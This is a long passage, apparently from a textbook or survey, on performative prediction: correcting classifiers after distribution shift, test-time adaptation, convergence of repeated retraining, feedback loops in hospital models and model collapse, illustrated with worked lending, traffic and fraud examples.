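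Once the bank has the new prevalence, it can adjust its predictions without retraining. Suppose fraud was 10% of the old records and is now 20%. Fraud is now twice as common and legitimate transactions are 0.89 times as common, so the bank multiplies each transaction's odds of fraud by 2 / 0.89 = 2.25. A transaction with a 40% chance of fraud under the old conditions now has a 60% chance.

Some responses satisfy the label-shift assumption. Chen and colleagues describe one in which an outcome becomes more common when the classifier recognises it more reliably, because people imitate those who succeed. Suppose 20% of applicants are qualified, and a classifier is right about 80% of them and 90% of the rest, giving an overall accuracy of 88%. In this model, the qualified share is multiplied by 80/88, so it falls to 18.2%. The correction recovers this figure as long as the people who switched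 resemble the others in their new group.

Evasion breaks the assumption that the true positive rate stays fixed. Suppose fraud remains at 20% and the false positive rate at 10%, but fraudsters learn to disguise their transactions and the true positive rate falls to 50%. The detector then flags 0.5 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 18% of transactions. Since the bank still uses the old true positive rate of 80%, it calculates a prevalence of (0.18 − 0.10) / 0.70, or about 11%, and concludes that fraud has nearly halved.

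Acting on this estimate does further damage. If the bank changes the prevalence in its model from 20% to 11%, the estimated chance of fraud for a given transaction could fall from 60% to 44%, and with a threshold of one half the bank would stop flagging it. Investigating a random sample of 200 transactions, far fewer than the bank would need to train a new detector, would reveal the mistake. The sample would contain about 40 frauds, of which the detector would have flagged about 20 instead of the expected 32.

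### Distributionally robust training

Instead of estimating the new distribution, a deployer can look for a classifier that performs acceptably on every distribution in a chosen set U:

choose θ to minimise the largest average loss over all distributions Q in U.

For example, let U contain every mix of two groups in which the second group makes up between 20% and 50% of the population. Rule A has error rates of 5% and 20% in the two groups, and rule B has 9% and 11%. On the old 80/20 mix, A is better, with an average error of 8% compared with 9.4%. But A's worst average error over U is 12.5% and B's is 10%, so robust training selects B.

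The deployer doesn't have to name the groups. Peet-Pare and colleagues define the set as every distribution within a distance ρ of the old one, P:

U = {Q : D(Q‖P) ≤ ρ}.

One choice of D is the chi-squared divergence, which adds up (q − p)² / p over the rows of the table, where p and q are a row's old and new probabilities. The worst distribution in the set gives extra weight to whatever the classifier gets wrong, so robust training focuses on cases with high losses. This can help when badly served users leave. Hashimoto and colleagues used robust training to make more workers willing to keep using their autocomplete program. Importance weighting would instead give less weight to a group that had shrunk.

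A set around the old data need not contain D(θ), the distribution that arises once the model is in use. In the mail example, the move from 80/20 to 50/50 at the second office has a chi-squared divergence of 0.5625, so a company that wants to guard against it could set ρ to that value. When spammers remove their links instead, the divergence is

0.30² / 0.76 + 0.30² / 0.04 = 2.37.

The gamed population is therefore outside the set, even though it has the same share of links as the population at the edge of the set. The filter's worst error rate within the set is 28%, well below the 38% the company would see.

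The company could raise ρ to 2.37, but the set would then include populations in which the filter is wrong half the time. Preparing for all of them would probably make the filter less accurate on the mail it is likely to receive. No value of ρ is large enough if spammers invent a trick that never appeared in the old mail, because a distribution that contains a new kind of row has an infinite chi-squared divergence from the old one.

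The set also stays the same whichever model the deployer chooses, while D(θ) changes with the model, so some researchers move the set. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) centres it on data from the population that the deployed model produces. The paper measures distance by how much the cases' features would have to change, so the set can include combinations of features that don't appear in the data. Peet-Pare and colleagues also recentre the set each time they retrain. In their simulation of a majority and a minority, robust training raised the minority's accuracy from 54% to 66% but lowered the majority's to 74%, and overall accuracy fell from 84% to 73%. Both approaches need data from each new population.

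*Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* (2024) instead guards against errors in the distribution map. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe this as drawing a set of possible maps around a best guess and preparing for the worst one. Suppose the lender knows that its default rate is 0.06 + bθ, where θ is its forecast and b is an unknown number between 0.2 and 0.6. A forecast of 10% leads to a default rate between 8% and 12%, so it is wrong by at most 2 percentage points. Any other forecast could be wrong by more. The set contains the true response if the lender's range for b is right, but the lender has to measure the response to find that range.

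Robust methods have a mixed record even when nobody responds to the classifier. Bansak and colleagues note that neither training for the worst case nor looking for relations that stay constant across settings has consistently beaten ordinary training. They suggest that preparing for an adversary may be too pessimistic when a shift is the sum of many small, random changes.

### Test-time adaptation

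A neural network can also adjust itself to new cases as they arrive, without labels or the original training data. The best-known method is Tent, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, designed to make a network's predictions more confident. They measure uncertainty by entropy:

H = −(sum over classes c of p_c log p_c),

where p_c is the predicted probability of class c. With two classes, a prediction of 60% and 40% has an entropy of 0.67, and one of 90% and 10% has an entropy of 0.33.

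Tent changes only the network's normalisation layers, which rescale its internal signals and contain less than 1% of its parameters. For each batch of new cases, it does the following:

1. Recalculate the mean and spread of each signal from the new batch, replacing the values from training.
2. Make predictions for the batch.
3. Calculate the average entropy of the predictions.
4. Adjust the scale and offset of each signal slightly in the direction that lowers the entropy, and use the new settings for the next batch.

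According to *WISE-ATTA* (2026), the idea comes from the observation that many shifts make a model less confident without changing which class it predicts. A photograph of a dog in light fog may still look more like a dog than anything else. In experiments by Wang and colleagues on ImageNet photographs with artificial damage such as noise and blur, Tent had an error rate of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for recalculating the normalisation values alone. But Tent raised the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8% when a model trained on handwritten digits had to read house numbers from street photographs.

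Recent studies suggest that average results hide such failures. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) tested 15 kinds of damage at five levels of severity on small photographs. Tent raised accuracy by 13.3 percentage points on average, and from 56% to 81% at the highest severity. However, new normalisation values alone were enough for 12.2 points of the average gain, and each method reduced accuracy in six or seven of the 75 conditions. These were mostly mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, where the original model was already at least 90% accurate.

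The failures can be much worse on medical images. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, trained a model to detect tumours in tissue images from one hospital and adapted it to others. About half of the images at each of these two hospitals contained tumours:

| New hospital | True share with tumours | Predicted before adaptation | Predicted after adaptation |
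|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | 50.2% | 37.2% | 47.6% |
| Hospital 5 | 50.4% | 15.0% | 0% |

At hospital 5, the shift had already moved most tumour images to the normal side of the decision boundary. Tent keeps that boundary fixed and makes each prediction more confident, whichever side it falls on, so it moved the remaining tumour images to the normal side too. Across all pairs of hospitals, Tent raised average accuracy only from 87.4% to 87.9%, and on a substantial fraction of pairs it did no better than guessing.

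Nielen and colleagues reduced the problem by weighting each predicted class equally in the update, which raised the average to 96.5%. They acknowledge that this may work less well when the classes are very unbalanced. *Balanced Prompt Adaptation against Entropy-Induced Collapse for Test-Time Binary Segmentation* (2026) describes a similar collapse in models that separate objects from their background, where the more common class can dominate the updates. Collapse is also more likely when the original model is weak, according to *ZeroSiam* (2025).

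These experiments involve damaged photographs and different hospitals, rather than people trying to get a particular decision. Evasion is probably harder for Tent to correct, because a successful disguise makes the classifier confidently wrong. If the classifier gives a fraudulent transaction a 10% chance of fraud, Tent would lower the entropy by moving that chance towards zero. Fraudsters would also supply some of the cases used to adapt the model, which might let them deliberately influence it.

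### Using early outcomes

Sometimes the response changes people's outcomes but not their features. When the lender's new prices raise the default rate from 6% to 8.4% among otherwise identical borrowers, every importance weight is 1, and the classifier flags the same share of people as before. Test-time adaptation can't correct for the change either, because it uses only the features, which are the same as before. The lender needs some information about new outcomes, but it may not have to wait for the final outcomes.

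Bansak and colleagues propose combining a recent group's early outcomes with an older group's final ones. For the lender, the early outcome could be whether a borrower misses a payment in the first three months. The method has two steps:

1. In the older group, estimate the chance of default given the borrower's features and whether they missed an early payment.
2. Apply these chances to the more recent group, and train a model to predict the result from features alone.

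Suppose 20% of heavy users of credit in the older group missed an early payment. Half of those who missed one defaulted, as did 10% of the rest, for an overall rate of 18%. Under the new prices, 40% miss an early payment, so the new forecast is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26%. Bansak and colleagues tested the method on asylum seekers in the Netherlands and on an early education programme in the United States. The method's squared error was substantially lower than that of a model using only old final outcomes or only early ones.

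The method assumes that early outcomes predict final ones in the same way as before. If the lender starts phoning everyone who misses a payment, and this cuts their default rate from 50% to 25%, the true overall default rate is 16%, but the method still estimates 26%.

### Matching the correction to the response

| Response | Correction that may help | What has to hold | Corrections likely to mislead |
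|---|---|---|---|
| Action on the prediction changes the outcome | Early outcomes | Early outcomes predict final ones as before | Importance weighting, label-shift correction and test-time adaptation |
| People game their features | Robust training | The set includes the gamed population | Importance weighting, label-shift correction and test-time adaptation |
| People improve | Importance weighting | p(y\|x) is unchanged, and the old data include people like them | Label-shift correction, unless those who improve look like people who already had the better outcome |
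| The decision determines which outcomes the deployer sees | Importance weighting by the inverse of the chance that an outcome is recorded | The reasons for decisions are on record, and every kind of case sometimes has a recorded outcome | Label-shift correction, if error rates differ between recorded and unrecorded cases |
| Badly served people leave | Robust training | The set gives enough weight to the group that is leaving | Importance weighting towards those who remain, which can speed up the departures |

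## Retraining on data the previous model helped to produce

Once borrowers have repaid or defaulted, the lender can retrain on the new outcomes and no longer needs a correction that works without labels. But the old model's prices helped to cause those outcomes, and the retrained model will set different prices. After its first year of pricing by forecast, the lender sees that 8.4% of borrowers defaulted instead of the 6% it had forecast, so it raises its forecast to 8.4%. Loans become more expensive again, and 9.36% of borrowers default. The lender needs to know whether its forecast will ever catch up with the default rate.

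### A forecast that comes true

In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani argued that a published forecast of prices can still come true when people react to it. Simon argued the same that year for elections, where voters may join the side ahead in the forecast or rally to the one behind. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the argument in its simplest form. Let θ be a forecast between 0 and 1, and let R(θ) be the outcome, also between 0 and 1, that follows once people know the forecast. The forecast comes true if R(θ) = θ. Since R(0) can't be below 0 and R(1) can't be above 1, the difference R(θ) − θ is at least zero when θ is 0 and at most zero when θ is 1. If R is continuous, the difference must equal zero for some θ between 0 and 1.

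For the lender, R(θ) = 0.06 + 0.4θ, so the forecast that comes true is 0.06 / (1 − 0.4) = 10%.

If the outcome does not vary continuously with the forecast, there may be no forecast that matches the outcome it produces. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise. For instance, every driver might take a bridge when a traffic service forecasts that fewer than half will, and avoid it otherwise. A service that used yesterday's traffic as today's forecast would then alternate between forecasts of 0% and 100% forever.

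The 1954 argument also doesn't include a method for finding the right forecast. Retraining is one way to search for it, but it can fail even when R is continuous.

### Retraining as a repeated step

Perdomo and colleagues call the idealised form of retraining repeated risk minimisation. At each step, the deployer chooses the model with the lowest average loss on the distribution that its last model produced:

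θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises the average of loss(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ_t).

Suppose the lender's loss is the squared difference between its forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment. The best forecast on any set of records is then the default rate in those records, so θ_{t+1} = R(θ_t). Subtracting 0.10 from both sides gives

θ_{t+1} − 0.10 = 0.4(θ_t − 0.10).

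Each retraining therefore leaves 40% of the remaining gap, and the forecast approaches 10%.

Now take a traffic service that forecasts the share of drivers who will use a bridge instead of a tunnel. Drivers avoid the route that they expect to be busy, and

R(θ) = 1.1 − 1.2θ,

with results below 0 or above 1 counting as 0 or 1. A forecast of 50% would come true, but the service starts at 60%.

| Times retrained | Lender's forecast | Gap from 10% | Bridge forecast | Gap from 50% |
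|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 4 points | 60% | 10 points |
| 1 | 8.4% | 1.6 | 38% | 12 |
| 2 | 9.36% | 0.64 | 64.4% | 14.4 |
| 3 | 9.74% | 0.26 | 32.7% | 17.3 |

The bridge forecast overshoots by more with each retraining. From the ninth retraining on, it alternates between 0 and 100%, although a correct forecast was available all along.

Retraining leaves a performatively stable model unchanged, as with the lender's forecast of 10%. Stability means only that no other available model better fits the data collected while the stable model is in use. A stable model can still be a poor one, as the lender's forecast was, since only 6% of borrowers defaulted under the flat rate.

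### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the population's response is weak enough compared with the curvature of the loss. Their theorem uses three quantities:

- **Sensitivity, ε.** If two models are a distance d apart, the distributions they produce are at most εd apart. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance one would have to move the cases in one distribution to turn it into the other.
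- **Strong convexity, γ.** The loss curves upwards at least as steeply as a parabola with second derivative γ, so a model at distance m from the best one faces a slope of at least γm.
- **Smoothness, β.** If a case changes by one unit, the slope of the loss with respect to the model changes by at most β.

The proof compares two deployed models, θ and φ, by how far apart they are after retraining. G(θ) denotes the model produced by retraining on D(θ).

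1. If θ and φ are a distance d apart, D(θ) and D(φ) are at most εd apart.
2. G(φ) is the best model on D(φ), so the average loss on D(φ) is flat there. (If it lies at the edge of the permitted range, a similar argument applies.) On D(θ), the slope at the same point is at most βεd.
3. Let m be the distance between G(φ) and G(θ). Since G(θ) is the best model on D(θ), the slope at G(φ) is at least γm.
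4. It follows that γm ≤ βεd, so m ≤ (εβ/γ)d.

If εβ < γ, retraining brings any two models closer together, so there is exactly one stable model, and each retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ. With the squared loss, β and γ are both 2, so this bound equals ε. For the lender, ε is 0.4, because a one-point rise in the forecast raises the default rate by 0.4 points. This matches the factor in the table. For the bridge, ε is 1.2, so the condition fails and convergence is not guaranteed.

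Retraining can fail if any one of these conditions doesn't hold. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a loss of βyθ, where θ lies between −1 and 1 and the outcome y is εθ. This loss is a straight line in θ, so the best model is always at one end of the range. Retraining from any positive θ gives −1, and retraining from −1 gives 1, even if ε is so small that the population barely changes.

A deployer can increase γ by adding a penalty to the loss. Suppose the traffic service adds (θ − 0.6)² to keep its forecasts close to the original 60%. This doubles γ to 4 and lowers the factor to 0.6, so retraining converges. But the penalty makes the final forecast too high. The service predicts that 53% of drivers will take the bridge, and only 46% do.

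Moving only halfway to the new estimate at each step avoids this bias and gives forecasts of 60%, 49%, 50.1% and 49.99%. This is an example of repeated gradient descent, in which the deployer takes a limited step towards lower loss before each release. The smaller step works here because the response is self-defeating, so a full step overshoots and the forecasts swing back and forth. If each extra point of forecast instead raised the outcome by 1.2 points, a half step would still multiply the gap by 1.1 each time, so partial updates would only slow the divergence.

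### How the theorem fares in a credit simulation

Perdomo and colleagues simulated retraining with data on 18,357 loan applicants, about 45% of whom had defaulted. They let applicants change three of ten features: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open and how many real estate loans they had. After the lender released each model, applicants shifted these features in the direction that lowered their predicted risk, by an amount proportional to ε. Their chance of default didn't change. The lender then retrained the model, a logistic regression with a penalty that made its loss strongly convex.

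Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to converge when it was large. Of the values tested, only ε = 0.01 met the condition εβ < γ, but retraining also converged at some higher values. The theorem covers the worst-case response of a given strength, and the simulated response was milder. Failing the condition is therefore a reason to watch retraining closely, but it doesn't prove that retraining won't converge.

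The simulation is weaker evidence about real applicants because it generates behavior from a formula whose sensitivity to changes in the rule is known. Real applicants might ignore a small change in the rule and all react to a slightly larger one, which would make their response much less smooth than the simulated one.

### Data that the model can't affect

In practice, a model affects only some of the people in its data. Lee and Zrnic represent this with their mixture of a responsive part, D(θ), and an outside part, P_t, which has weight α. They show that the outside part reduces the factor in the theorem to

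(1 − α)εβ/γ.

Suppose a quarter of drivers never see the bridge forecast, and half of these always take the bridge. The overall share is then

0.75(1.1 − 1.2θ) + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.95 − 0.9θ.

The factor falls from 1.2 to 0.9, so retraining converges. The first four forecasts are 60%, 41%, 58.1% and 42.7%, and the forecast comes within one point of 50% after 22 retrainings. In this example, any fixed share above one sixth is enough for convergence, because 1.2 × (1 − 1/6) = 1.

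Keeping old records in the training data has a similar steadying effect, because they describe a population that no longer exists, but it makes the forecast less accurate. Suppose every driver sees the forecast, and a quarter of the training data always consists of old records in which 60% took the bridge. The factor is again 0.9, but the forecast settles at 51.3%, while 48.4% of drivers take the bridge.

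An outside source that moves creates a different problem. Suppose a quarter of the lender's borrowers have loans whose price it can't change, and their default rate, p_t, follows the economy. The default rate across all borrowers is

0.75(0.06 + 0.4θ_t) + 0.25p_t = 0.045 + 0.3θ_t + 0.25p_t.

The factor is only 0.3, so the lender would soon reach a stable forecast if p_t stayed constant. But if p_t rises by 2 points every year, the stable forecast rises by 0.25 × 2 / 0.7 = 0.71 points a year. Because the lender learns from last year's borrowers, its forecast ends up 0.71 points below the actual default rate each year. If p_t rises by 4 points a year, the error doubles.

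Lee and Zrnic prove a general version of this result. They measure the extra loss compared with deploying the current stable model in every round, and bound the total by a constant times

starting distance from the stable model + total movement of the stable model.

They also simulated strategic borrowers, using credit data on 30,000 people. In one version, the outside group's average features changed at random in every round, and retraining did better when that group's weight shrank quickly. In the other, the outside group stayed the same, and retraining did best when the data came entirely from that group. A large unaffected group therefore helps only if it is also reasonably steady, so a lender can't conclude that retraining will keep its model up to date just because the model has little influence.

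### Populations that remember earlier models

So far, the population has responded only to the current model. But a borrower who fell behind under last year's prices may still be behind this year, and news of a changed rule takes time to spread. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace the distribution map with a transition map, which gives the next distribution from both the current distribution and the deployed model:

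d_t = Tr(d_{t−1}; θ_t).

They assume that the next distribution moves by at most ε per unit of change in the current distribution, plus ε per unit of change in the model. Retraining then converges if

ε(1 + β/γ) < 1,

which is stricter than the condition for a population without memory.

Suppose the lender's default rate is 0.02 + 0.4 × (last year's default rate) + 0.4 × (this year's forecast). The lender uses last year's default rate as its forecast, so the two effects add up, and the gap from 10% is multiplied by 0.8 each year. Without the direct effect of last year's rate, it would be multiplied by 0.4. Starting from 6%, the forecast therefore takes 17 retrainings instead of 5 to come within 0.1 percentage points of 10%. If both effects were 0.6, the multiplier would be 1.2 and the forecast would diverge, even though it would converge if the forecast's effect of 0.6 were the only one.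 Brown and colleagues use an example of this form to show that their stricter condition is necessary.

A deployer could instead wait to retrain until the population has finished responding to the current model. Brown and colleagues tested this on the credit data from the earlier simulation, with one group of applicants responding to the current model, another to the previous model and a third to the one before that. At the two weaker response strengths, waiting three rounds between updates reduced the number of retrainings needed. But retraining every round reached the stable model sooner. Waiting therefore makes most sense when retraining is expensive.

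The slower retraining schedule did little to protect people who learned about the new rule late. Over the first ten rounds at the middle response strength, the fastest group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest when the lender retrained every round, and 2.09% more when it waited.

Accuracy rose much faster than the model settled, except when the response was strongest, so a deployer that cares only about accuracy may not need to wait for full convergence. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to verify in practice that a population follows a fixed transition map. Their results are therefore best understood as conditional: ordinary retraining is sensible if people don't react too strongly to the model or to their own past.

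### When a hospital retrains on its own successes

When doctors use a model's predictions to decide which patients to help, a new model trained on the outcomes can underestimate how much those patients needed help. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) describes a score that predicts emergency admissions and identifies a certain drug as a risk. Doctors take patients off the drug, and fewer of them need emergency care. If analysts then fit a new score to the patients' original prescriptions and their eventual outcomes, it will understate the danger of the drug.

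Suppose a patient has a 50% risk of admission without help. Staff do more for patients with higher scores, so the actual risk is 0.5 − 0.6 × score. The first score is 50%, and the help it prompts lowers the risk to 20%. After the hospital retrains the model, the score becomes 20%, so staff do much less and the risk rises to 38%. The next scores are 38%, 27% and 34%, and they settle near 31%. That figure is correct for a patient who receives the help that a score of 31% prompts. A doctor who takes it as the risk without help will underestimate that risk by 19 percentage points.

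If help is twice as effective, the risk is 0.5 − 1.2 × score, or zero where that would be negative. The score then alternates between 50% and 0, so similar patients get intensive help under one version of the model and none under the next. Liley and colleagues prove that, in a more general setting where higher scores lead to more help and more help lowers the risk, the scores settle if staff react mildly enough and alternate between two values if they react too strongly. Even when the scores settle, they generally don't lead to the best use of a limited budget for helping patients.

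Liley and colleagues also show that a better fitting method can produce worse results once interventions affect the data. A hospital might then reject a new model that would have been more accurate if nobody had acted on the old one. They suggest retraining on a hold-out group for whom nobody calculates a score. In the example, this group would show a risk of 50% every time. They warn that a 2019 US Food and Drug Administration proposal to let developers update models if they monitor performance is "potentially seriously flawed" because of the problems with retraining on data affected by interventions.

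Self-fulfilling predictions cause a different failure. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated a model that predicts death in intensive care, using 31,269 patient records with a death rate of about 10%. When the model wrongly predicted a death and the doctor trusted it, the simulation recorded a death. This represents a doctor giving palliative care to a patient whom treatment would have saved. The simulated hospital then retrained the model on these records.

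The model began with a false positive rate of 20%, meaning it predicted death for 20% of the patients who would have survived with treatment. That rate kept rising over 50 updates, although Adam and colleagues reset the model's threshold after each one to bring it back to 20%. The AUC barely changed because the model still ranked patients in roughly the same order, so someone who monitored only the AUC would have missed the rise.

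A simplified case shows why resetting the threshold doesn't help. Suppose the hospital retrains only on its newest records, doctors always trust the model, and the ranking of patients never changes. Out of 900 patients who would survive with treatment, the model flags 180, and all of them die. The records now contain 720 survivors. To flag 20% of those, the hospital has to lower its threshold until the model flags 144 of them. In the next group of 900, the model flags 324 patients, the 180 it would have flagged before plus 144 more. The true false positive rate is now 36%, but the rate calculated from the hospital's records is still 20%. After another round, the true rate is 49%. If doctors followed only half of the wrong predictions, the first update would raise the true rate to 28% instead of 36%. Adam and colleagues likewise found that sceptical doctors greatly reduced the effect.

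Their results contradict some common advice about retraining. When the model's predictions had no effect on the records, a random forest updated over the years did much better than one trained only on the earliest data. When the model's mistakes entered the records, the one that was never updated did better. Retraining on only the past year of data, which earlier work had recommended after a change in the hospital's record system, was one of the worst choices. Refitting on all the data, including the original training set, gave one of the smallest increases in false positives. Recent data help a model adapt to a shift it did not cause, but they also contain the largest share of outcomes that the model influenced.

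The simulation assumes that each mistake has the worst outcome, but a real patient might survive despite receiving less treatment. It also leaves out the benefits of correct predictions. It is evidence of how errors can build up, but not of how often they do in hospitals. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) still describes updates as essential for handling shifts and policy changes, but warns that they can amplify a model's errors unless developers work to prevent it.

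### Models that train on their own output

Generative models can produce training data directly, as when text written by one language model ends up in the training set of the next. This may cause model collapse, in which later models lose parts of the original distribution. Whether collapse occurs depends heavily on whether the new text replaces the old text or is added to it.

Suppose 10 out of 1,000 human texts contain a rare phrase. A model learns this rate and writes 1,000 texts, each with a 1% chance of containing the phrase. If these texts replace the originals, the next model learns whatever rate they happen to have. The rate changes randomly from one generation to the next, and once it reaches zero the phrase can't return. The phrase is more likely than not to disappear within 30 generations, and it has a 99% chance of disappearing eventually.

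If each batch is instead added to all the earlier texts, it makes up a shrinking share of the total, so chance variation matters less each time. The standard deviation of the phrase's rate never exceeds about 0.25 percentage points. Accumulating texts protects less against systematic error. If each model uses the phrase only 90% as often as its training data do, the rate falls from 1% to about 0.66% after 100 batches. If each batch replaced the previous one, the rate would be practically zero by then.

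According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Bertrand and colleagues proved in 2023 that retraining a generative model converges if the share of generated data is small enough. This resembles the effect of unaffected data on the bridge forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe collapse in large language models as a hypothetical scenario. The arithmetic of replacement shows how collapse could occur, but a developer who keeps the original data and continues to collect human text runs a much lower risk.

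### What a deployer can check

A deployer can estimate whether retraining is settling down by comparing successive changes in its model. The lender's forecast rose by 2.4 points and then by 0.96, so the ratio is 0.4. If the ratio stays the same, the remaining changes will add up to

0.96 × 0.4 / (1 − 0.4) = 0.64 points,

which puts the stable forecast at 10%. The bridge forecast fell by 22 points and then rose by 26.4, a ratio of −1.2. A negative ratio is a sign of a self-defeating response, for which smaller steps may help. A ratio above 1 is a sign that the model is running away. For a model with thousands of parameters, it is easier to compare the predictions that successive versions make on one fixed set of cases.

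These ratios are unreliable in small samples. With 10,000 borrowers a year, the lender's second change of 0.96 points has a standard error of about 0.3 points. A steadily worsening economy can also produce a series of changes that looks like borrowers responding to the model. Changes that shrink towards zero show at most that the model is close to stable. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that stability is easy to check, because it only requires comparing the deployed model with the best model on the data that the deployed model produced.

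It also helps to know how much of the training data the model couldn't have affected. The deployer can record, for every case, which version of the model made a prediction and whether anyone acted on it. If the estimated factor without unaffected data is q, with q above 1, convergence requires an unaffected share of more than 1 − 1/q, as long as that part of the population stays fixed. A hold-out group can supply some of the unaffected cases. Old records can also stabilize the model, but the deployer should test the result on current cases because the forecast may settle at the wrong value.

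The deployer has to decide how often to release a new version. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish greedy deployment, which releases the model after every update, from lazy deployment, which uses many cases from the current population to refine the model before releasing it. Lazy deployment requires fewer releases but more data. They report that greedy deployment works particularly well when the population responds weakly to the model, and that lazy deployment converges faster when the response is strong.

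Release dates also affect what the training data represent. If the lender changes its prices in March and retrains in April, most of the defaults in its records will come from loans made under the old prices. If it waits until borrowers under the new prices have had time to default, it can see the response to a single set of prices, but it must use an outdated forecast until then.

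## Choosing a classifier with the response in mind

Retraining leads the lender to a performatively stable forecast of 10%. This differs from the performatively optimal forecast, which has the lowest average loss once we count the change in defaults that each forecast would cause.

Under squared loss, a forecast θ that leads to a default rate of R has a performative risk of

PR(θ) = (θ − R)² + R(1 − R).

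Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, describe the two parts as error and uncertainty. Error is zero when the forecast equals the default rate. Uncertainty can remain even then, because one number can't match both the borrowers who default and those who repay. Uncertainty is highest when half of them default and zero when all or none do.

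| Forecast | Default rate | Error | Uncertainty | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 0.0036 | 0.0564 | 0.06 |
| 6% | 8.4% | 0.0006 | 0.0769 | 0.0775 |
| 10% (stable) | 10% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The optimal forecast is zero. It is 6 percentage points too low, but it keeps loans at their cheapest, so defaults stay at 6% and there is less uncertainty. Every retraining since the original forecast of 6% has raised the performative risk. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, an optimal model need not be stable. If the lender forecast zero and then retrained as usual, its forecast would climb back towards 10%.

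In a group of borrowers more likely to default, let the default rate be R(θ) = 0.6 + 0.35θ. Retraining settles at a forecast of 92.3%, with a risk of 0.071. The lowest possible risk, 0.05, comes from forecasting that everyone will default, which makes loans so expensive that 95% do. With the cheapest loans, 60% would have defaulted, so the optimal forecast causes 350 extra defaults per 1,000 borrowers.

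### Learning and steering

As we saw with silent trials, a new model's performative risk is its loss on the current population plus the change in that loss when the population shifts to the one the model produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to lower this risk. Learning reduces the first part by fitting the current population better, and steering makes the second part negative by moving the population to where prediction is easier.

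Both of the lender's optimal forecasts reduce risk only by steering, that is, by changing how borrowers behave. Moving the forecast from 10% to zero raises the risk on the current borrowers from 0.09 to 0.10, but steering then lowers it by 0.04. In the riskier group, moving the forecast from 92.3% to 100% raises the risk on the current borrowers from 0.071 to 0.077, and steering lowers it by 0.027. Fewer people default in the first group and more in the second, but both changes count as improvements because they make outcomes more predictable. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (2021) warns that minimising this kind of risk means getting people to behave in ways that make them easy to classify, which may not be good for them.

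Tsoy and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a company that forecasts how well its drug works, where a higher forecast raises the cure rate through the placebo effect. Suppose the cure rate is 0.3 × the forecast + 0.7 × 60%. A forecast of 60% would be accurate, but a forecast of 67.5% minimizes the loss. It raises the cure rate to about 62%, so the company exaggerates by about 5 points to reduce the loss by less than 1%. If the drug would have cured 40% of patients, the optimal forecast is 32.5%, which discourages them and lowers the cure rate to about 38%.

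### How bad a stable model can be

Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where ε and γ are the sensitivity and strong convexity from the convergence theorem for retraining, and L is the most that the loss can change when a case changes by one unit. For the lender, L is 1, ε is 0.4 and γ is 2, so the bound is 40 percentage points, while the actual distance is 10 points.

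With a bound this loose, the stable model can be very bad. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) construct a case in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk of all. The same can happen to a lender. If R(θ) = 0.125 + 0.75θ, each retraining removes a quarter of the gap to the stable forecast of 50%. That forecast has a risk of 0.25, the highest of any forecast, while forecasts of 0% and 100% both have a risk of 0.125.

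If the performative risk is convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere, a deployer can find the optimal model by moving step by step towards lower risk. Miller and colleagues prove that the risk is convex when ε is at most γ/(2β) and the distribution map meets a further condition, which the lender's does. Here β is the smoothness from the same theorem, which is 2 for the lender, so the limit on ε is 0.5. That is half the limit below which retraining is sure to converge. When ε is between 0.5 and 1, retraining converges but may converge on the worst forecast. The limit doesn't apply to every problem. If publishing an election forecast shifts the vote margin in proportion to the model's parameters, the performative risk under squared loss is convex however strong the response is.

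### Fitting a model of the response

If the lender knew R, it could calculate the best forecast without further trials. Miller and colleagues propose estimating the response and then optimising as if the estimate were exact:

1. Deploy a series of randomly chosen models and record the data that each produces.
2. Use regression to estimate how far the data move for each unit of change in the model.
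3. Collect more cases under a baseline model.
4. Shift those cases by the estimated response to each candidate model, and choose the candidate with the lowest loss.

For the lender, forecasts of 0% and 10% produce default rates of 6% and 10%, respectively. If the default rate changes linearly with the forecast, these two points determine the line.

This method can need far fewer samples than general methods that search by trial and error. To come within Δ of the lowest risk with d parameters, it needs a number of samples that grows as d/Δ, compared with d²/Δ² for the general methods. With 10 parameters and a Δ of 0.01, these expressions equal 1,000 and 1,000,000. In a simulation of loan applicants who change their features, the method needed a few thousand samples, while trial and error had not fully converged after a million. But the simulated applicants responded linearly, as the method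 assumed.

A wrong response model can lead to a worse choice than retraining. Suppose the lender tries forecasts from zero to 50% in its riskier group and correctly finds that the default rate is 0.6 + 0.35θ in that range. It assumes the same formula holds for higher forecasts, so it forecasts 100% and expects a risk of 0.05. But the default rate never exceeds 80%, because a fifth of the borrowers can afford any price, so the risk is 0.20. Retraining would have settled at 80%, with a risk of 0.16. More data from the same range of forecasts would not have revealed the mistake.

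According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Lin and Zrnic showed in 2024 that the excess risk from this approach has two parts. One part comes from errors in the model of the response, and more data can't remove it. The other shrinks as 1/√n with n samples. When data are scarce, an imperfect model can therefore beat a method that doesn't model the response, as long as the model is not too inaccurate.

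### Testing small changes

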